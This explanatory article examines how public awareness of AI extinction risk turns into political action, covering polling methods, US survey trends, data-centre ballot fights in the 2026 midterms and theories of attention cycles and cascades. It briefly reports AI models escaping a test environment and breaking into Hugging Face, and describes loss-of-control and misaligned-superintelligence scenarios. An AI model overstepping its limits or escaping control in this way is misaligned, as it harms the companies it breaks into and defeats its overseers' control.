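# How public attention to AI risk turns into political engagement

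## AI risk as a public issue

AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes severe harm, up to human extinction. Until about 2022, it was mainly a subject for philosophers, computer scientists and readers of science fiction. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try, and within a year newspapers, pollsters and legislatures had taken up the subject. By the November 2026 US midterm elections, voters in dozens of places were deciding whether to let the AI industry build near their homes.

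Most research on how the public has responded comes from the United States and Britain. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed this research in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* and warned against applying the results to other countries. People in China and India, for instance, are often more optimistic about AI than Americans or Britons.

### What the terms mean

One common way of sorting AI risks comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments asked for after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. More than 100 experts gave guidance on the report, which divides the risks into three groups. "Malicious use" covers people who use AI for fraud, computer break-ins or weapons. "Malfunctions" are failures of the system itself, which range from invented facts to more serious failures. "Systemic risks" come from the spread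 of AI through society, and include job losses and people becoming less able to think and choose for themselves.

Much of the talk of extinction concerns what Bengio and colleagues call loss of control, a malfunction in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. They judged that the systems of 2025 were not capable of this, but their evidence stops before December 2025, and such judgements quickly become outdated. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). Although the security breach OpenAI described was well short of a permanent loss of control, the models had clearly gone beyond where OpenAI intended.

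An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, arrived at the idea by sorting dangers by how many people they threaten and whether the victims can recover. A fatal car crash is final but affects few people, while a world war with conventional weapons would be global, but humanity could eventually recover from it. Only a danger that is both global and final counts as existential. The definition therefore includes some futures in which people survive but permanently lose the chance of anything better. Most people don't understand the term this way, and the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), a research centre at Oxford, conceded that "existential risk" is jargon, whereas "extinction risk" would be clear to everyone. This matters to pollsters who have only one sentence in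 which to ask about the risk.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Bostrom's paper already listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways the world might end. In his example, the makers give it a mathematical problem and, without malice, it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. For this to happen, the makers must get the goal wrong, and the AI's superior intellect must give it the power to act on that goal. Bostrom openly marked the second condition as an assumption. Much of the later dispute among experts is about these two steps and how soon anyone could build such a system.

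Bostrom also explained why people would find such dangers hard to handle. Humans learned to cope with car accidents, earthquakes and epidemics by trial and error because these happen repeatedly, but there has been no earlier existential disaster to learn from.

Nearer harms are those that people can already see or expect to see soon. They include job losses, the effect of chatbots on children, the loss of privacy, and the side effects of data centres, the warehouses of computer servers on which companies train and run AI. People who live near data centres worry most about their electricity bills. Experts disagree about which of these harms count as AI risks. Bengio and colleagues include job loss but leave out privacy and environmental damage, which the previous year's edition had covered. Separate names for nearer harms and extinction risk are still useful, because a person can protest against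 a data centre without believing that AI could cause extinction, and a person who thinks extinction likely may not object to a data centre nearby.

### Who takes part

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build AI systems. Safety researchers study how those systems could go wrong and how to prevent it. Many of them work for the companies, which is why their resignations make news. Campaign groups such as the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI try to turn worry into petitions, protests and laws. Funders, mostly foundations and wealthy individuals, pay for much of the research and campaigning. Industry lobbies try to keep regulation light. Lawmakers decide which of these people to listen to, and the next election influences their choice.

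In the United States, much of the lobbying money goes through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. The best known is Leading the Future, which is backed by technology executives and investors who want rapid development and lighter rules. By June 2026 it had raised over $100 million and intervened in nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

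AI companies are divided over regulation, however, so the contest is not simply between industry money and a worried public. Fortune (2026) reported that "pro-innovation" groups had spent $22 million by late June and "pro-safety" groups nearly $28 million. It described Anthropic as favouring wide regulation and OpenAI as favouring more leeway.

### A short timeline

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn't?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces most of the resignations in this list.

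- July 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a book-length argument that such a system could escape human control.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.
- May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, leaves Google to speak freely, and hundreds of researchers and executives sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction.
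- November 2023: governments meet at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit.
- May 2024: Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI amid disputes over safety.
- September 2025: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence for general readers.
- February 2026: Mrinank Sharma resigns from Anthropic's safeguards team, just as US opinion is turning against data centres.
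- July 2026: OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in, and more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies ask the US government to support tools for pacing development.
- September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a warning that draws over 100 million views.
- November 2026: Democrats win control of Congress in midterm elections that anger over data centres helped to shape.

### How surveys and experiments work

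A representative survey is an attempt to learn what millions of people think by asking perhaps a thousand of them. Ideally every adult would have the same chance of selection. That is too expensive in practice, so pollsters set quotas for age, sex, politics and the like, or afterwards give extra weight to the answers of groups they reached too seldom. If they do this well, the error that comes from chance alone is small, and a standard formula, which Dreksler and colleagues set out, gives its size:

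margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of people who gave a certain answer, n is the number of people in the survey, and 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. With p at one half and n at 1,000, the margin is 0.031, or about 3 percentage points either way. If pollsters repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true figure. For a subgroup of 100 people, the margin is almost 10 points, so a headline about what young or college-educated people think may be based on very little data.

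The formula accounts only for chance in who gets sampled. It does not correct for reaching the wrong people, which happens often in AI research. Of 112 studies that Dreksler and colleagues could classify, 43% had recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments. The formula also does not correct for people who answer without having an opinion. In 2022 the polling firm Ipsos asked Britons about a politician it had made up, and 12% claimed to know at least "a fair amount" about this person. An "I don't know" option lets people avoid giving an opinion they don't have, but only 11% of the questions about AI in Dreksler and colleagues' database offered one.

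Question wording also matters, and the most important difference here is whether the question names AI. A prompted question names its subject, as in "How worried are you about AI?" An open question lets respondents choose the subject, as in "What is the most important problem facing the country?" Someone may sincerely tell a pollster that AI is worrying but never think about it otherwise. Asking people to pick one issue from a list falls between the two, because it reminds them that AI exists but also makes them weigh it against issues such as food prices.

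A survey that finds readers of a book about AI more worried than non-readers cannot show that the book worried them, since worried people are more likely to pick it up. To test whether a message changes people's views, researchers use a randomised experiment. They divide the participants into groups by chance, show one group the message and the other group nothing (or something unrelated), and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the groups are random, they should be alike in everything but the message, so a large enough difference in their answers can be attributed to it. Suppose that 46% of 1,000 people who read a warning want stricter laws, against 40% of 1,000 who did not. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about 4 points between groups of that size, so the warning probably had an effect. Most experiments of this kind end after one online session, so they don't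 measure whether the effect lasts until the next month or leads anyone to attend a town meeting.

### The puzzle

For years, majorities in many polls have said that AI worries them. Dreksler and colleagues thought that Americans and Britons probably leaned towards concern, but found that results differed between surveys and that many people held both hopes and fears. The worry appeared early, but for a long time very little came of it. Lichtenberg points out that when Hinton left Google in May 2023, there was no public backlash for his warning to join, and data centres were not yet a political issue.

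Researchers had little survey data that could show the gap between worrying about AI and acting on that worry. In Dreksler and colleagues' database of survey questions about AI, which runs to 2023, 88% of the questions dealt with what people knew or believed and only 7% with what they did.

Large numbers of people first acted on AI by opposing data centres. After the state elections of November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported signs that the issue had resonated with voters, though no exit polls could confirm it. Several pollsters then found that national opinion shifted in February and March 2026 from an even three-way split to majority opposition. Local opponents had begun acting before that shift, and in the first three months of 2026 they blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion, according to a count that Lichtenberg cites.

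In November, opponents of data centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, as PBS News reported in *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

Polls taken around that election differed on how much AI mattered to voters. A majority told exit pollsters that data centres were a top issue for them, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) reports that Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found that AI ranked last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. Both findings can be true, because a voter may count data centres among several top issues but still decide on the cost of living, and may not think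 of a data centre as "AI".

People may have been voting about their electricity bills, in which case the ballot results are weak evidence of how worry over AI turns into action. A Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 77% feared higher electricity rates supports this explanation. But people object to a data centre in their area even more than to a nuclear plant, which is hard to explain by bills alone. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said in the webinar Mills covered that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI" but felt the world slipping out of their control. His recollections of campaign conversations are weaker evidence than a poll, but none of the polls mentioned here measured both concerns about bills and fears about AI in the same people.

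Politicians did eventually respond to the warnings about extinction. Within about two days of Coxon's resignation, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and politicians in Britain were calling for a treaty or a ban. Sharma had given a similar warning in February, which drew about one million views. Lichtenberg argues that anger over data centres in the months between the two warnings had made a political response more likely. The order of events fits this explanation, but the Hugging Face break-in and the employees' letter also came between February and September, and either could have had the same effect.

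## Awareness, concern, salience and engagement

The November polls are hard to reconcile partly because "caring about AI" can mean four different things. Awareness means having heard enough about a risk to name it. Concern means telling a pollster, when asked, that the risk is worrying. Salience is how high a person ranks an issue against all others, especially when unprompted. Engagement means giving time, money or a vote to the issue, for example by petitioning, protesting or donating.

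An engineer who knows the argument that AI could cause extinction, and thinks it silly, is aware but not concerned. A retired teacher who worries about AI only when a pollster calls is concerned, but AI has little salience for her. For an investor who gives a million dollars to a super PAC because he wants lighter AI rules, the issue is highly salient and he is engaged, but he may not be concerned.

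Attitude researchers make a similar distinction. Dreksler and colleagues explain that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that feelings don't translate directly into action. A poll that measures only one of awareness, concern, salience and engagement is therefore poor evidence about the other three.

The four also need to be measured differently. Awareness and unprompted salience require open questions, and concern requires prompted ones. Counts of votes, protests and signatures are better evidence of engagement than what people say they would do. Long data series are rare even for awareness, concern and salience. Our World in Data (2026) charts two repeated YouGov surveys, one on job automation and one on whether robots will surpass human intelligence, and describes them as "among the few sources" that show trends over time.

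### Awareness

The best series of surveys on awareness is in the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk). The Observatory works to make such risks better known. Since December 2022 it has asked Americans to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts people as aware if they list AI. "Robots" and "computers" also count, but "technology" does not.

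The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in August 2026. With 300 participants, the margin of error for the latest figure is:

1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66 / 300) = 0.054

That is about 5 points either way, or a range of roughly 29% to 39%. The December figure of 24% has a range of roughly 19% to 29%. The two ranges just touch, which might suggest that nothing had changed. But for that to be so, both surveys would have to be wrong by almost their full margins, in opposite directions. The proper test uses the margin for the difference between them:

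1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66 / 300 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 300) = 0.072

The rise of 10 points is larger than this margin of about 7, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Its true size could be anything from 3 to 17 points. By the same test, the increase from 15% to 24% was also probably real, but the one from 12% to 15% could easily have been chance.

The Observatory also thinks awareness is growing faster than before, though it calls this more speculative. Awareness grew by about 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and by about 1.25 points a month after that. The difference is 0.8 points a month, with a margin of error of about 1.1, so the apparent acceleration could be noise.

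None of these calculations correct for who took part. The Observatory recruited participants on Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for pay, and accepted adults in the United States who spoke fluent English. These people probably spend more time online than the average American, and may have seen more about AI. The Observatory also noticed that some participants contradicted themselves or didn't take the questions seriously, and warned that the 34% means little on its own. The trend is better evidence than the level, as long as the kind of person who uses Prolific hasn't changed much since 2022.

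Another problem is that the question counts people as unaware if they have heard the case for extinction by AI but think that nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change are all likelier. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans in an August 2023 YouGov poll said that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. Four months earlier, 12% of the Observatory's participants had named AI without prompting. Apparently, most people would accept the idea when a pollster suggested it, but few would raise it themselves. Some of the rise since then may therefore come from people who already thought AI could be dangerous and have moved it up their list.

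### Concern

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The results below are percentages of US adults and come from Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026).

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
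| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Concern about AI rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Awareness of extinction risk from AI was only 12% in April 2023, so most of the people who had become concerned must have been worried about something other than extinction or ranked other extinction risks higher. By December 2025, awareness had doubled to 24%, but concern had stayed at its 2023 level.

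One possible explanation is that the people who learned about extinction risk were already concerned. Another is that Pew's question doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so a person who was slightly uneasy in 2023 and terrified in 2026 would give the same answer both times. Pew also ran its 2026 survey in late June, so it missed any effect of the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI disclosed in July.

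Answers to questions about particular harms did change. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Bentley University and Gallup found that nearly 40% thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. People can evidently become more pessimistic about jobs without changing their overall balance of concern and excitement.

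Concern about the speed of AI development is also widespread. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC. 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and a quarter thought the pace was about right.

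This is almost the same as the 63% in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), which dates from February. The two surveys differ too much to show whether a summer of alarming news changed anyone's mind. Pew recorded 16% as "not sure", and excluding them raises its figure to 75%. YouGov (2026) found 71% in May, while a September poll of registered voters found half. The choice of pollster can therefore affect the result as much as several months of events.

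The partisan gap also varies from poll to poll. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was moving too quickly, but in a YouGov poll from around the start of June the figures were 71% and 66%. Neither party has much of an advantage on the issue, as Labow reports that 23% of adults trust the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% trust neither. Concern varies little with age among most adults. About eight in ten Millennials, Gen Xers and Baby Boomers told Quinnipiac University (2026) in March that they were very or somewhat concerned.

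These polls don't show how much of the concern is about extinction. A person can think AI is moving too fast because of what it might do to her job. Early in the year, 41% of workers told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that they were worried about losing their jobs or some of their hours to AI.

### Salience

The best-known American measure of salience is an open question that Gallup has asked for decades: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Gallup sorts the answers into categories, none of which is specifically about AI. The closest is "advancement of computers/technology", which 1% of respondents named in both August and September 2026, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. The category has not risen above 1% in any month since November 2025, the earliest month covered by the results that Gallup (2026) released in May. In September,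 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration.

Some answers about AI are probably counted in other categories. A worker who fears that AI will replace her might say "unemployment". But unemployment and jobs were also at 1% in September, so even if all those answers were about AI, the total would be only about 2%. It is harder to know how many people who named the cost of living were thinking of data centres raising their electricity bills.

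Small changes in this series mean very little. Gallup (2026) gives a margin of error of 4 points for its July survey of 1,200 adults. The formula for a simple random sample gives only 2.8, but Gallup also accounts for the precision lost by weighting the answers to match the population. The margin is much narrower for shares close to zero, but half a percentage point is still only six respondents.

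Polls about the election produced much larger numbers. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) compares several of them, and the table below adds results from Gallup, Mills and Reason. TrueDot, a polling company, surveyed 1,952 registered voters just before the election.

| Poll | What people had to say about AI or data centres | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September | The country's most important problem, with no list | 1% | Gallup |
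| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% | Mills |
| NBC News, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% | Reason |
| TrueDot, October | The most important of 15 issues in their vote | 3% | Lundry |
| AP Voter Poll, November | "Crucial" | About 25% | Lundry |
| TrueDot, October | An influence on their vote, after a yes-or-no question | 33% | Lundry |
| NBC News exit poll, November | A crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress | 56% | Lundry |
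| TrueDot, October | "A lot" or "some" influence, with no yes-or-no question first | 57% | Lundry |

The figures are lower where questions made people choose between issues than where people could rate each issue separately. In the NBC exit poll, 90% of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran, 73% immigration enforcement and 56% AI and data centres. These add up to 382%, so the average voter gave that rating to almost four of the five issues. Far fewer voters put AI first when they could name only one issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports from its own exit polls that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most crucial issue.

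The wording of a rating question also affects the answers. TrueDot split its sample at random and asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote. It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked only those who said yes how much. The result was 57% in the first group and 33% in the second. That gap is far too large to be chance, so the wording almost certainly caused most of it.

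Lundry thinks people will say an issue mattered somewhat when a pollster asks how much it mattered, but that many will say it didn't matter if given the chance. This is plausible, but 33% isn't necessarily the true figure either, because a yes-or-no question gives people an easy way to dismiss a minor influence.

A group on the other side of the AI debate got a similar result to the TrueDot survey, which OpenAI paid for. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had worked to keep out of Congress. AI came last among 13 issues that the 1,502 registered voters said they cared about, although half of them thought AI was moving too fast. An AI company might prefer to find that voters have other priorities, but the two sponsors had opposite interests, so sponsorship is unlikely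 to explain the low ranking.

Voters may have clear preferences even on an issue they rank last. When Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies, according to Mills. Lawmakers can expect most voters to approve if they support strict rules, but they have little reason to fear voters if they do nothing.

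### Issue publics

National averages can hide a small group of people who care a great deal. The political scientist Philip Converse described such groups in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), using interviews in which researchers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years. Many people's answers changed almost as if they were guessing. Converse concluded that large parts of the public had no real opinion on a given issue, and that stable views belonged mostly to "issue publics", the minorities who followed an issue and cared about it.

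In 1990 another political scientist, Jon Krosnick, argued that these people differ from others in how important an issue is to them personally. Their views on it are more stable than other people's and have more influence on which candidate they prefer. Because few people can care this much about many issues, each issue public is small.

A small issue public can matter more to a politician than a large majority. Suppose that 60% of voters mildly favour strict rules on AI, but only one in a hundred of them would change their vote over it. A lawmaker who opposes the rules would lose the votes of 0.6% of the electorate. Now suppose that 5% of voters strongly oppose the rules, and four in ten of them would change their vote. A lawmaker who supports the rules would lose 2%, over three times as much. These numbers are invented, but they show why a lawmaker might reasonably side with 5% of voters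 against a majority. Intense minorities are also more likely to donate, call their representatives and vote in primaries, which adds to their influence.

In Gallup's September 2026 data, only 1% of Americans named abortion as the country's most important problem, and fewer than 1% named guns. Both issues have had organised and influential supporters and opponents for decades. The 1% figure for AI is therefore compatible with either a powerful issue public or none at all.

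To tell which is the case, researchers would need to know whether the same people give that answer every time. Gallup interviews a new sample each month, so its 1% could be a committed group or different people each month who had just seen AI in the news. Gallup also asks about the country, whereas Krosnick's idea concerns what matters to people personally. The NBC exit poll, in which 23% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial", is a poor substitute because voters could call as many issues crucial as they liked. The polls are consistent with an AI issue public of a few per cent, but nobody has shown that it exists, or how many of its members care about extinction rather than jobs or data centres.

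People who want fewer rules may also be an intense minority. The backers of Leading the Future are few, but they have a lot of money and a direct interest in the result.

A majority that cares only mildly about an issue has much more power when it can vote on that issue directly. In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council approved land for data centres, and residents collected enough signatures to put the decision on the November ballot. Lundry reports that voters overturned it by about 80%. Collecting signatures takes weeks and depends on people who care intensely, but once the question was on the ballot, anyone who had come to vote for a governor could also vote against the data centres with little extra effort.

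### Do the four form a ladder?

Campaigners may assume that awareness, concern, salience and engagement happen in order, so that people first hear about a risk, then start to worry about it, then rank it above other issues, and finally act. If this were right, awareness would be the obvious place to start, because nobody could reach the later stages without it.

The survey figures don't fit the ladder, on which each step should have fewer people than the one before. Awareness comes before concern, yet awareness of extinction risk is 34% and Pew's figure for concern about AI is 52%. The comparison is slightly unfair because the two questions are about different things, but the problem remains when both are about extinction. In 2023, far more people agreed that AI could threaten humanity than named it unprompted. A person can therefore accept that a risk exists, and perhaps worry about it,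 without having had it in mind before being asked.

Data centre opponents are a clearer exception. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centres, 23% said higher electricity bills, 15% said harms from AI, 15% said strain on the power grid and 13% said water use. Both bills and AI were available as answers to the same voters, so the poll helps to settle which of the two they were voting about, and bills came first. But as many voters named harms from AI as named strain on the grid, so AI was a real part of the opposition. Another part had little to do with bills or AI. More voters said their vote was affected by politicians who "aren't listening" (28%) than by the data centres themselves (23%).

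The size of the local majorities also suggests that many opponents were unaware of extinction risk, at least as the Observatory measures it. According to Lundry, about 77% voted to restrict data centres in the median local contest. If half of a town's adults voted, those votes would represent 38% of all adults. The Observatory counts only 34% as aware, so even if all of them had voted for restrictions, some of the votes would have come from people who were unaware. Turnout varied, and these towns may not resemble the Observatory's sample, but it is very unlikely that people had to be aware of extinction risk to oppose data centres.

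Many of these voters probably also skipped the salience step. They didn't have to rank data centres above the cost of living, because the subject was already on the ballot. Distance seems to have mattered more. Lundry cites a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters were split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town.

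People may not need to be aware of extinction risk to support strong policies against it. In earlier surveys, the Existential Risk Observatory found that some people it counted as unaware supported a government-mandated pause in AI development.

The ladder works better when applied to one harm at a time. The residents who collected signatures in Wilmington must have known about the project, objected to it and given it priority over other uses of their time. Similarly, someone who resigns from an AI company over extinction risk has almost certainly heard of that risk beforehand. People who organise a campaign probably need to go through all four steps, though not always in the same order. A person might go to a meeting because a neighbour asked, and only become worried there. For people who just vote or sign a petition, a single prompt at the right moment may be enough.

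It remains unclear whether people concerned about one harm come to worry about another. Someone who joins a campaign over electricity bills might meet people who fear superintelligence and come to share their fear, or might just as easily stop campaigning once the developer withdraws. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for months or years and ask them repeatedly about both harms.

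## Why attention comes in waves

Warnings that AI could cause extinction drew wide public attention in 2014 to 2015, in 2023, and in 2025 to 2026. The first two periods seem to have been attention waves, in which coverage and public interest rose and then partly fell. The third may not be over. The basic argument for worrying changed little across the three periods, so it can't explain by itself why attention rose when it did.

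### How interest rises and fades

The best-known explanation comes from Anthony Downs, an American economist. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public attention to most domestic problems goes through an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages:

1. **Pre-problem.** The problem exists and may be serious, but only experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** The public suddenly notices the problem, often because of dramatic events, and is confident that society can solve it quickly.
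3. **Realising the cost.** People learn that a solution would be expensive and would take benefits away from large groups, which may include themselves.
4. **Gradual decline.** Some people get discouraged, some push the thought away because it frightens them, and others get bored. By then, another issue is usually in its second stage.
5. **Post-problem.** The issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes that governments set up during the excitement usually survive.

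The events of 2023 fit the second stage well, as alarm came with hope of a quick remedy. An open letter in March proposed a six-month pause, and governments held a summit in November. A remedy would also have required the kind of sacrifices Downs described, because many people find AI useful and a few companies have invested heavily in it.

After that, Downs's cycle fits AI less well. Downs expected revivals to be sporadic and didn't suggest that they would grow larger than the original wave, but in 2026 a single resignation from an AI company reached a far larger audience than any before it. He also listed three features that problems in the cycle tend to share. Most people don't suffer much from the problems, the arrangements that cause them benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not exciting, or no longer are. AI clearly benefits a powerful minority. Most people don't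 suffer much from it yet, but extinction would affect everyone. AI is also still exciting, because companies keep releasing more capable systems.

Downs's cycle could explain why one burst of interest fades, but it doesn't explain why the next is bigger. He thought that conditions are usually worse before the public notices a problem than afterwards. The opposite is more plausible for AI, because the systems of 2026 can do far more than those of 2023, including more that is dangerous. A larger wave of attention may therefore partly be a reasonable response to a larger risk.

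Downs relied on his own impressions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested his idea by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas compared, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak than before it, which supports Downs's view that an issue rarely returns to obscurity. Housing was an exception. Its share of activity was 17% in the decade before its 1940s peak and averaged about 16% in the three decades after. The count is also an indirect measure of public attention, since a government can reorganise an office without attracting public interest.

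One lasting result of the 2023 wave of attention was the *International AI Safety Report*, which came out of the Bletchley summit and was still appearing in 2026.

### Long calm and sudden change

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offered a different account in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They called it punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology for species that stay the same for a long time and then change quickly. Politicians can attend to only a few issues at once, so they leave most of them to small groups of officials, companies and specialists who tend to share a favourable view of their field. Outside critics achieve little until they give the issue a more negative image and take it to places where these groups have less control, such as courts, state governments or other committees of Congress. The worse image draws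 in more of these institutions, and their hearings and lawsuits then damage it further.

Their best-known example is American nuclear power. In the 1950s it stood for progress, and a few friendly regulators oversaw it. Critics later portrayed it as dangerous and took their case to the courts and state governments, and by the end of the 1970s utilities had stopped ordering new plants.

AI has followed a similar course in some respects. In early 2023 it mostly astonished people. By 2026 many Americans associated it with lost jobs and higher electricity bills, and the dispute had spread to town councils, governors' offices and local ballots. Baumgartner and Jones can explain more easily than Downs why a later wave might be larger, because each new place that takes up an issue gives critics another chance to be heard. But their account doesn't predict when a calm will end, and almost any history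 can be divided into calms and bursts in hindsight. They also assume there is an established policy for critics to overturn, whereas in 2022 the United States had very little policy on AI risk.

### How a small change can tip a crowd

Both accounts describe the public as a whole. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) instead models individuals who watch one another. It covers yes-or-no choices, such as whether to join a strike or a riot, where how much a person stands to lose by acting depends on how many others are already doing it. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before she will.

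In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people in a square, each person will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in. That makes two rioters, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, and everyone else's stayed the same, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join a single rioter, so the riot would end with one participant. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter pointed out that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

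He summarised the process in one equation:

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

Here r(t) is the share of the crowd that has joined by step t, and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. The crowd stops growing when F(r) = r. A jump of this kind can also happen when thresholds don't run evenly from 0 to 99. If they follow a bell curve with an average of 25, raising the standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) from 12 to 12.5 increases the predicted number of participants from about 4 to nearly all 100.

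The model fits public statements about AI better than private worry. A researcher who says her employer's product could kill everyone risks her job and reputation, but she risks less if colleagues have already said so. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, claimed that many people in the industry were in this position. He wrote that executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private. If he was right, many insiders' earlier silence was poor evidence of what they believed, and one resignation could have prompted several of them to speak.

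Nobody measured these people's thresholds in advance. Once the outcome is known, anyone can always find a set of thresholds that would have produced it. The model therefore shows how a small cause can have a large effect, but not that this happened in a particular case.

### Cascades, true and false

A cascade is a chain in which people adopt a belief or take an action because they see others do so. The rioters in Granovetter's model may have known all along what they wanted and waited until enough others had joined to make it safe. In an information cascade, people change their minds because they treat what others say as evidence.

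Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each person privately receives a hint that is right 70% of the time. They announce their verdicts one by one. The first two people follow their hints and say "true". The third person's hint points to "false", but she can work out that two hints favor the claim and only one goes against it, so she sensibly says "true" as well. Everyone after her is in the same position and also says "true", whatever their own hints.

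A thousand people may now agree, but their agreement rests on two hints. The chance that both were right is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the chance that both were wrong is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The crowd is therefore right with a probability of:

0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.84

It is wrong about 16% of the time, even though everyone behaved reasonably. If all thousand people had revealed their hints, the right answer would have been almost certain.

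*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how a striking event can set off an "availability cascade" of public concern about a danger. The event makes people talk about the danger, and the talk makes it easier to imagine. More people then find it plausible, because people tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic). Others agree to protect their reputations, whether or not they believe it. Both groups add to the talk. Some activists and companies try to start such cascades. Environmental groups publicise disasters to win support for regulation, and businesses publicise enormous damages awards to win support for limits on lawsuits.

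Kuran and Sunstein were mostly concerned with scares they considered costly mistakes, such as the alarm over Alar, a chemical that farmers sprayed on apples. They proposed giving civil servants more protection from sudden public demands. But a cascade can spread a true belief as easily as a false one, and their examples also included the struggle for black civil rights and the fall of communism. They thought such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems.

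The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no evidence that he was right, as Lichtenberg also argues. Calling the reaction a cascade doesn't refute him either. Specialists' opinions are better evidence, but only to the extent that they formed them independently. The three Anthropic researchers who publicly backed Coxon knew far more about AI than most of his readers, but they worked at the same company and probably discussed the subject with one another. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three specialists who had never met.

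### What the news media add

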